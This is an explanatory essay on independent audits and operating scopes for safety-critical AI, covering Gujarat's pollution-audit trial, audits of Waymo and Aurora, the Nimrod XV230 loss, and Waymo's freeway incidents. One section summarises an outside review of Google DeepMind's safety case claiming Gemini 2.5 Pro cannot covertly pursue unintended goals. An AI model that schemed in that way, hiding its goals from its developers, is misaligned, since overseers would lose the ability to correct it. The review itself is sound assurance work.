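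According to Crowell & Moring, carmakers had called the reporting too burdensome for the benefits, and commenters also had concerns about the independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory. The carmakers' reaction is unsurprising, because a company that can certify its own vehicle and start charging for rides has little reason to volunteer for a stricter examination. Companies with the least to hide would probably be the most willing to volunteer.

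Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, from 2028.

### Who should pay the assessor

AI developers that commission outside audits, as Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora have, generally choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence on how this affects the results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. Each plant hired its own auditor. On paper, the penalties for cheating were severe, and an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when an honest one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

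Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
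- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' most closely earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

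The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, though some false reporting continued. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. The worst polluters accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues argue convincingly that only the dirtiest plants had much to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity but mostly reserved this for extreme violations. The size of the average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated drop from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

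The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The changes probably depend on each other. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be weaker if a plant could still hire the most lenient firm. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, set fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* attributes the reform to the trial's results.

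AI assessors face almost the same conflict of interest, since an assessor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The remedy of rechecking results and paying a bonus for accuracy applies less well to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments, and if the numbers differ widely, somebody is probably wrong. But no instrument measures the safety of a driverless car, and two honest assessors may disagree about whether the evidence supports a release, so there is no true figure on which to base a bonus.

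A regulator could still recheck parts of the work. A second team could rerun a sample of the simulations, or plant known errors in the test records to see whether the assessor notices them. Later crashes would give some evidence of the assessor's judgement, though for rare accidents that evidence might take years to appear.

Random assignment also needs a pool of assessors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the trial's first year, but far fewer firms could competently assess a driverless car. Learning how such a product works takes months, so yearly rotation would waste much of the effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audits, and these would suit AI too. Perhaps the most transferable finding is that honest reports reduced pollution only where a plant expected the regulator to act on them. Similarly, an assessor's rejection of the sepsis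 software is of little use if the hospital can install it anyway.

A regulator could apply this by keeping a list of competent assessors, assigning one to each product for perhaps three years, and paying it a set fee from a fund that developers contribute to. The assessor would send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and would not sell the developer advice on fixing the faults it found. Developers would still pay for the assessments, but they could not reward an assessor for a favourable verdict.

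### Cost, delay, secrecy and scarce expertise

Assessing a conventional safety system costs little. Lundteigen estimates that one or two people need a few days to prepare and another day or two for the visit and interviews, because they spot-check the main documents instead of reading everything. Assessing an AI product takes more work because the assessor has to examine data and run tests. The Gujarat reform had gross costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of roughly $7,300, although the researchers call these figures tentative. Cost is a fair objection to outside assessment of the warehouse cart, but a weak one when software doses patients in fifty hospitals. A small developer may struggle to pay, and the EU lets companies below certain size limits give notified bodies simpler technical documents. The examination itself should still be equally strict, because a small company's software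 can kill as many people as a large company's.

Delay can be a stronger objection. In the earlier example, the assessment prevented 0.2 deaths on average. If the software would save one life a month, a three-month wait would result in three more deaths, and the assessment would do more harm than good. However, that estimate comes from the developer, and checking it is part of the assessor's job. Most of the wait can also be avoided if the assessor joins while engineers are still designing the product and reviews each stage as they finish it. Only the review of the last stage then delays the release. Intertek observes that delays often arise because companies think about independence too late. For an urgent repair to a product already in use, the assessor can review the change after installation.

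Developers also worry about trade secrets. This is a reason to limit what an assessor publishes, but an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement can still see everything. NHTSA, for example, can read Tesla's reply even though the public can't. The harder problem is that outsiders then can't judge whether the assessor did a good job. Publishing the questions, the version and conditions examined, the verdict and any objections would let outsiders spot an obvious omission without giving competitors the source code.

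The shortage of experts is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. Many of the people who best understand large neural networks work for the developers or would like to. But much of the work requires other knowledge. An experienced nurse could have found the missing ambulance notes, and a safety engineer who can't train a model can still see that an argument rests on an untested assumption. Where only the developer's own staff can judge a technical point, a separately managed team inside the company could assess it, and outsiders could recheck a sample of that team's work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. An assessor who doesn't understand the product may be worse than none, because the hospital will rely on the verdict and relax its own checks. If no competent assessor is available, the developer should limit the product to uses where a mistake can do little harm.

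## What an outside audit examines, and what its verdict shows

Even a competent assessor can vouch only for what they have examined. Companies use "independent audit" for examinations of at least four different things.

| Object of the audit | Access the assessor needs | Faults they can find | Faults they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management process | Policies, interviews with staff, site visits | Skipped reviews, untrained staff, hazards that nobody owns | A wrong decision by people who followed the procedure |
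| Safety case | The whole argument, the evidence behind it, and people who work with the product | Missing hazards, unsupported claims, evidence from the wrong setting | Errors in the original test data, behaviour that nobody has tested |
| Product under test | A working copy of the version in use, and realistic conditions | Dangerous behaviour in the situations tested | Rare failures, situations that nobody thought to test |
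| Records of use | Complete logs, incident reports and outcomes | Failures that have already happened, including failures of staffing or setting | Harm that nobody recorded, failures still to come |

Whether an audit would have caught the problem of the missing ambulance notes in the invented hospital depends on what it examined. Someone auditing the management process would have found a hazard log, a qualified safety officer and an entry closed according to the rules, and would have passed the hospital. Someone reviewing the safety case could have read the control, "clinician to confirm fluid history before approving", and asked for evidence that doctors on a busy ward can do this. A tester who gave the software complete records would have seen sensible doses, and would have found the fault only by deleting the ambulance fluids from a few of the records. Someone examining the records of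 use could have found the problem by comparing the ambulance crews' paper sheets with the electronic record, but only after patients had received the extra fluid.

### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing the programme that manages Waymo's safety case and the one that provides remote assistance to its cars.

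For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence for them and manage the process. They also interviewed employees to check whether the company follows these policies. TÜV SÜD concluded that the programme satisfies ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. It also found that the programme follows a guide to assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

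For remote assistance, the auditors reviewed training and working practices and watched the operation for several days. They concluded that it follows a second guide, which AVSC released in November 2023.

According to Waymo, both audits mainly examined its management process. TÜV SÜD checked that the company has a sound method for arguing that its cars are safe, which is different from checking the argument itself. Waymo's chief safety officer likewise said the purpose was to verify the company's "methods and processes". The blog post announcing the audits summarises the results but doesn't include the auditors' report, the number of people they interviewed or any weakness they found. Auditors who spend months inside a company usually find something to improve, so the summary probably leaves out the most informative part of their work.

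A month later, the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed the remote assistance programme that had just passed the audit. Waymo added its alert for sudden surges in requests only after the power cut, so the programme probably passed without one. TÜV SÜD may still have done its work well, because auditors can truthfully report that agents are well trained even if nobody has tested how many requests they can answer at once. Waymo's summary mentions no such test.

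### Edge Case's audit of Aurora

Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, examined a safety case more directly in a three-month audit of Aurora's driverless trucks, and announced the result in June 2026. The auditors reviewed the structure of the entire safety case, then checked a sample of its claims against the evidence. Edge Case chose the sample itself, so Aurora could not steer the audit towards the strongest claims.

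The criteria included NHTSA's safety elements and the AVSC guide that TÜV SÜD had used. They also included UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, and ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronics in road vehicles.

Edge Case found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". The press release says these findings emphasise the driving system's "maturity and readiness for America's highways", which is a claim about the trucks, although all three findings concern the safety case. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, from Trucknews, calls the evidence Edge Case checked a representative sample. Neither account gives the size of the sample or the number of claims that needed more work.

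### From "it passed" to "it is safe"

People who hear that a product passed an independent audit tend to conclude that it is safe. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The assessor examined the right object.
2. The criteria were ones that an unsafe product would fail.
3. The assessor had enough access to notice a failure.
4. The assessor was honest and careful.
5. Neither the product nor its use has changed since.

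The Waymo audits are weakest on the first premise. Inferring that a car is safe from a good process requires assuming that people who follow the process reliably reach the right answer. A good process makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as in the example of the invented hospital, where the two safety officers also followed their process.

The second premise is doubtful for at least one of the standards. ISO (2022) defines the structure and meaning of an assurance case but sets no requirements for the quality of its contents. The 2011 edition, ISO's *Systems and software engineering*, required only that the contents and the structure exist. A developer could claim that doctors will check each patient's fluid history, cite a training slide as evidence, and have every part the standard calls for.

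The AVSC guide covers some of what ISO leaves out. It recommends that assessors judge whether the arguments are credible and well supported, and gives criteria and examples for doing so (AVSC, 2025). It was published on 14 October 2025, only weeks before Waymo announced its results. The companies it applies to were also involved in producing it. Waymo and Aurora are both members of the consortium (Blanco, 2025), and Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* mentions the company's contributions to the guide. Their engineers know more about driverless vehicles than almost anyone else, so criteria written without them would probably be worse. But a company has little reason to propose a requirement that it would fail. Assessors also have no settled method to use instead. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, notes that developers have put great effort into building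 safety cases, while systematic ways of evaluating them remain underdeveloped.

Edge Case reports that it had broad access to Aurora's systems and teams, but it still checked only a sample of claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety case contains 500 claims and five of them lack adequate evidence. An assessor who checks 50 claims at random has a 59% chance of missing all five, and would have to check about 185 for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Random sampling is good at showing whether a safety case is generally sloppy but poor at finding a single fatal gap. An assessor looking for such a gap should first check every claim whose failure would kill someone.

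The fourth premise is questionable for Edge Case. Aurora hired the firm, which is the usual arrangement and brings the usual conflict of interest, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. According to the press release, he takes no part in selecting projects and does not review or influence the content of reports. There is no evidence to the contrary, and the companies disclosed the connection. However, a board normally oversees a firm's budget and its chief executive, so Edge Case's staff were assessing a client whose chief executive helps to govern their own employer. A harsh verdict would have been uncomfortable for them even if he never saw a draft. His board seat also fits badly with IEC 61508, which expects an independent organisation to have separate management.

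The fifth premise can soon stop being true when a company updates its software regularly. Aurora hired Edge Case in early 2026 while it was expanding its network and validating new capabilities, so the product was already changing when the audit began. The press release doesn't name a software version or a set of routes. The finding that Aurora actively maintains its safety case is reassuring because it suggests that staff revise the argument when the trucks change, though it may be that nobody outside the company has checked those revisions.

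Passing an audit is still evidence that a product is safe. A company with no real safety case would struggle to get through three months of questions from competent engineers, and preparing for those questions probably improves the safety case. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an unsafe product would have been to fail, and outsiders can learn little about that from the published summaries.

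### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system.

The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. BAE Systems, successor to the original manufacturer, had drawn up the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have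 prevented the accident.

The hazard list included the dangerous pipe as H73, but BAE had not assessed it properly and had marked it "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE had left 40% of the hazards open, and at handover meetings in 2004 it deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from its customer. QinetiQ's representative arrived at the critical meeting poorly briefed, and QinetiQ later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The project team then classified H73 as "Tolerable". The team had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case.

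QinetiQ could have checked a sample of the hazards instead of reading everything. With 40% of hazards open, the chance that ten chosen at random would all be closed is less than 1%. An hour with the hazard list would have shown that the safety case was unfinished, although finding out how dangerous H73 was would have taken longer. The failure was therefore mostly one of honesty by BAE, which withheld information, and of care by QinetiQ, which didn't look for it. Nimrod is weaker evidence about what a diligent audit would miss, because nobody carried one out.

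Some causes would have been a problem even for a diligent assessor. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing it and very few knew it existed. He adds that safety cases for old military aircraft tended to describe them as designed, ignoring wear and age. On the Nimrod, engineers had added a further hot-air duct in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989, and both changes contributed to the fire.

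Haddon-Cave also found that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had already made the same complaint at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector testified that auditors chased paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

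Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to stop buying safety cases from industry and write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. He also wanted an airworthiness authority independent of the people running the aircraft programmes. The two recommendations are compatible because the writers of a safety case need to know the product well, and its checkers need to be independent of whoever wants it approved. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the independent authority, according to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009).

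### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Reviewers can achieve a lot by reading the document closely, even without the access that QinetiQ had and didn't use. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a case that Google DeepMind had published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that case, the company argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The company gave some clarification of the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with it.

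The reviewers first tried to work out what the safety case covered. They couldn't tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The case applied to "internal deployment", but it didn't specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose supervision. They also couldn't tell whether "internal" meant all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that much of the world depends on.

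They also found no published analysis of how critical the system was, so they made their own from three factors: how severe the harm could be, how widely people would be exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. They judged that the system was probably highly critical and that the argument needed correspondingly strong evidence. When they traced how the model could cause severe harm, they found that ordinary unreliability could cause it even if the model had no hidden goals.

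The safety case also lacked an expiry condition. It depends partly on the model's limited awareness of its own situation, but such awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer has a commercial reason to increase it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The safety case for the sepsis software could lapse automatically if the hospital began using the software for children, or if doctors started rejecting twice as many doses as before.

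The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in an argument with about four person-months of work. However, the reviewers had no way to check whether DeepMind already had some of the missing analysis in its own files. An assessor with better access could begin by requesting those documents.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) try to make this kind of examination a standard procedure. They use "audit" mainly for a check of a system's results after release, and "assurance" for a check of both results and process throughout development. The definitions that go with IEC 61508 use "audit" for a check of procedures, so a reader can't tell from the word alone what an auditor examined.

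Their assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects. A responsibility matrix lists what each role should do at each stage, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring it afterwards. The assessor interviews each person with a set list of questions and collects the data, code, models and documents. For each topic, the assessor then grades the process and the outcome separately, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

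- The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
- Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
- The system meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

The first grade is the most useful innovation for safety-critical products because it lets assessors report that a client refused to hand over the logs, instead of passing the parts they saw. A hospital deciding whether to buy the product would also see the refusal.

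Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, neither of them safety-critical. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. They interviewed four employees there. The other, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They learned that managers had pushed for the document tool largely to show that the business was doing something with AI, and that its developers had not properly consulted its intended users. One of its designers said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". On the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

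Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance mostly thought the framework was sound and easy to learn. One found it too general, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and by referral. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

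The pilots tested only half of the method. Kim and colleagues learned about the process from interviews, but they could not grade the outcomes because they did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They also acknowledge that they have not tested their assumption that good process is linked to good results. Establishing that link would require following teams with and without the framework for years.

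The framework gives every topic equal weight, which may be reasonable for software that tags documents. A hospital or fleet operator would need to change this weighting before relying on the framework. If a product can kill, a single unresolved hazard like H73 should prevent a pass, however good the other grades are.

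## Restricting where and how the product may run

A developer can sometimes keep a product away from a hazard it can't handle. If a driverless car can't drive safely in snow, its operator can leave it in the garage on snowy days. Snow is then outside the car's operating scope, the stated conditions under which a product may run. A scope can limit where and when a product runs, who uses it, what inputs it accepts and what actions it takes.

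The scope sets where and how the product may run, while the intended purpose is the job the product is for. The sepsis software's purpose is to recommend fluids and vasopressors. Its scope might be adults in one intensive-care unit whose records show all the treatment they received before arriving there.

A product can have a narrow scope without being in a trial. A shuttle that will follow the same two-mile loop around an airport for 20 years has a narrow scope, but the restriction isn't meant to test whether wider use is safe. A trial can also have a wide scope, as when a company lets 50 cars drive anywhere in Britain, in any weather, for three months. Trials and narrow scopes are often combined. In a Utah state pilot, for example, an AI may prescribe only drugs on a short list.

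### How an operational design domain works

Vehicle engineers call the operating scope the "operational design domain". NHTSA defines it as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on geography, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

The developer begins by listing the conditions. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) gives the list that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved for its cars in November 2025:

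| Condition | Approved scope |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | Rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless running in widespread snow or ice |
| Time | All hours |
| Place | Mapped areas of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego |

This is a very wide scope, and Waymo tightens it from day to day, for example around certain road features or in bad weather.

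Next, something has to detect that the car is about to leave the scope while there is still time to respond. A map can show where the approved area ends, but ice is much harder to detect. The car also has to recognise the problem from much further away on a freeway, because gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 21 metres to stop it from 25 mph and about 140 metres from 65 mph.

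The car then hands control to a person or stops. If nobody is at the wheel, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means parking out of the way of traffic.

Finally, the developer has to test all of this. The tests should show that the car drives safely throughout the listed conditions, that it detects in time each way it might leave them, and that the handover or stop works wherever the car might need it.

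### "Locations and circumstances" in British law

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, whether a car counts as self-driving depends on the location and circumstances of the intended journey, so the same car could pass the self-driving test on a motorway and fail it on a country lane. Each authorisation must specify, for every self-driving feature, the "locations and circumstances" in which the Secretary of State thinks the car passes.

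If the car stops passing in some part of that scope, the Secretary of State can change the authorisation without the company's agreement. The change could remove motorways and leave city streets, as long as the Secretary of State could grant a new authorisation for what remains. There must also be rules to reduce the chance that someone unknowingly uses the car outside its reduced scope.

The Act is more detailed about the handover. Where a car has to be able to demand that its user take over, the rules must aim to ensure that:

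- anyone who might legally be in charge, including a disabled user, can perceive the demand
- the user has long enough to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- a second alert marks the end of the period
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The last requirement matters most for safety because it means the car can't simply rely on a user who may be asleep.

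### The argument from a narrow scope

A developer who relies on scope is making an argument with four premises:

1. The worst hazards lie outside the scope.
2. The product or its operator recognises the boundary in time.
3. The fallback, such as stopping or handing over, is itself safe.
4. Conditions inside the scope stay as the developer described them.

If all four hold, and the product also performs well in tests inside the scope, it is reasonable to consider the remaining risk acceptable. They probably do hold for the airport shuttle. It runs on a fenced loop at no more than 10 mph and can stop anywhere without much danger, and nobody digs up the road without telling the operator. The four are harder to satisfy on freeways.

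### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. At the time, one of its engineering directors said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different there (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Within a year, both construction and police activity had caused problems.

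In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving each time and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or done both. New software was meant to correct this and to slow the car down if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July.

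Despite the remedy, cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo then adjusted its scope to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo says that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident on 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

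On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The same day, Waymo stopped public freeway rides in all five regions where it offered them, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It continued testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

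These events count against every premise of the argument. The approved scope included freeways at all speed limits, and the list of conditions doesn't mention construction, so the scope as written included closed lanes with people working in them. Those are among the worst places for a driverless car to make a mistake.

The adjustment of 6 November shows why the boundary is hard to recognise. Waymo can mark planned closures on its maps, but a crew may start early, move its cones or close a lane after a crash. If a closure is not on the map, the car can avoid it only by recognising the cones, which it was failing to do. A restriction adds safety only if something can detect the boundary more reliably than the product can handle the hazard. A ban on freeway driving meets this condition because a map is enough to enforce it.

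Waymo recalled its cars in May because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had already tightened its weather limits as an interim measure, and it uses National Weather Service alerts to guide its response to floods. Later that month, an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta before the Weather Service had issued any warning and before Waymo's other triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

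The fallback is also less safe on a freeway. A car that has entered a construction zone at 65 mph can stop among the workers, cut back into fast traffic or keep going. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, one passenger said his car sped up in a construction zone in May while police chased it, and eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slowing down, as the June software was supposed to do, is probably the best of the poor options. Even on city streets, stopping can cause harm, as when a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

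Conditions may not stay as described. A freeway can change overnight, and a police roadblock can appear within seconds. A condition can also persist after the car loses sight of it. Waymo issued another recall in November after a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

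### Narrowing the scope in an emergency

Waymo's record is a good argument for restricting scope as an emergency measure. The company could take its cars off freeways within a day, without knowing how to fix the software, and continue to serve city streets. It also restricted freeway driving in May, before it identified the causes of the construction-zone incidents, according to its recall report to NHTSA. Compliance is easy to check because anyone can see whether a driverless Waymo is on a freeway.

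The measure moves some passengers from the freeway to city streets, where speeds are lower but there are more pedestrians and cyclists. That drawback is clearly acceptable for a few weeks while an unsolved fault could kill road workers, but a permanent restriction would need its own evidence.

Public authorities can also restrict where the product runs. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 let emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an area that its cars must leave or avoid within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This solves much of the recognition problem for a fire or a burst water main, because the car no longer has to recognize on its own that the street is closed. It would help less with a moving roadblock on a freeway, since a car at 65 mph travels more than two miles in two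 minutes.

Deciding when to widen the scope again is harder. Waymo lifted its freeway restrictions twice in 2026 after making improvements, and both times its cars again mishandled closed lanes. ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV as noting that the latest construction-zone incident came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV should be reluctant to accept a description of the new software as evidence, because it had good descriptions of the old remedy, which did not prevent the latest incident.

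### Deriving the boundary from data

Experts usually write the list of conditions early in a project. They can often give a sensible range for each condition, but find it harder to specify how the conditions interact. An aircraft may be able to land safely in strong wind or in poor visibility but not in both at once, and its safe landing speed may depend on each.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose calculating the boundary from records instead. Each recorded set of conditions that belongs in the scope becomes an "anchor point". The method then gives any new set of conditions, *x*, a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each anchor, and combines the scores:

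α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

The new conditions are in scope if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that tonight's wind and visibility score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 against three past landings. The combined score, α(*x*), is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, the aircraft may land, although no single landing would have been close enough alone. If the records also include conditions known to be out of scope, the method shrinks the influence of nearby anchors until all of those conditions score below the threshold.

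Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a real aviation problem. The same records always produce the same boundary, so an assessor can reproduce it. The boundary also follows the data closely, whereas a simple shape drawn around all the points might include conditions in which the product shouldn't run.

The method guarantees that a dangerous condition will be excluded only if somebody has recorded it. Developers set the threshold by deciding how often they will tolerate wrongly excluding acceptable conditions, although wrongly including a dangerous one is the more serious error. Christensen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the calculated region converges in volume on the true one, but a rare and deadly condition may occupy very little volume. People also have to choose what to measure. If nobody records where the cones are, the method cannot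 draw a boundary around them, however much freeway driving the data covers.

### Models that accept any text

Waymo's list of approved conditions has five rows. An equivalent list is hard to imagine for a general-purpose language model, which may draft a will in one conversation and discuss chest pain in the next. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this range of uses makes the model's risk intractable to assess, because each possible application has its own hazards. Most assessments examine a model's general properties without stating the conditions of use. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain from driverless cars and defining one for the application, so that assessors have a limited set of hazards to examine.

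Khlaaf also warns against equating safety with a system doing what its designers intended. For example, designers may require a driverless car to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would be that it not make other drivers brake or swerve hard in the process. A product can therefore do its job within its scope and still hurt someone.

Setting the boundary is harder for text than for roads. Instruments can measure a vehicle's speed and position, but whether a message is within a text model's scope depends on its meaning and often on facts outside the text. "My chest feels tight" could come from a patient, a nurse or a novelist. The developer could train a second model to screen messages, but that model would make mistakes too. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method for this reason, noting that such a detector would need its own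 operational design domain.

Products usually refuse requests outside their permitted use. This is harmless when someone asks a banking assistant for a poem, but refusing to answer a person with chest pain could be the most dangerous response available. In that case, the product should at least tell them how to get emergency help.

A developer can usually restrict what surrounds the model more easily than the model itself. The developer can control who can open it, which fields it reads and which outputs it can produce. Ordinary software can enforce these limits without interpreting the conversation.

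### A scope for an emergency department

Suppose a hospital wants an AI built on a language model to sort walk-in emergency patients by urgency. Its intended purpose takes one sentence. A usable operating scope takes a page, and might begin like this, with invented limits:

| Condition | Inside the scope | How to detect the boundary | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Walk-in desk of one emergency department | The software runs only on the desk's computers | Nobody can open it |
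| Patients | Aged 18 or over, not known to be pregnant, able to describe their symptoms | Date of birth, and two questions the nurse must answer | A nurse sorts the patient |
| Measurements | Pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen level and temperature, all under 15 minutes old | The software checks the fields and times | No result until someone repeats the measurements, with a nurse sorting the patient meanwhile |
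| Complaint | One of 60 problems on a list | The nurse picks from a menu | "Other" sends the patient to a nurse |
| Output | One of five urgency levels, which a nurse confirms | The software can display nothing else | It gives no diagnosis and sends nobody home |
| Version | The version the hospital tested | The software checks its version number at start-up | It stays off until the safety officer approves the new version |

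Following Khlaaf, the hospital should add a safety requirement that does not depend on the AI being right. A simple fixed rule could set a minimum urgency for dangerous measurements, such as a very low oxygen level. The AI could raise a patient above that minimum but never put them below it.

The menu of complaints is the most debatable row. It makes an open-ended text model more like a conventional program, with inputs that the hospital can list and test. But it also removes much of the reason for using a language model, which might have noticed an important detail in the nurse's notes, such as a recent long flight. The hospital could let the model read the notes but use them only to raise a patient's urgency. A misread note could then waste a doctor's time and delay other patients, but it couldn't move the patient it describes down the queue.

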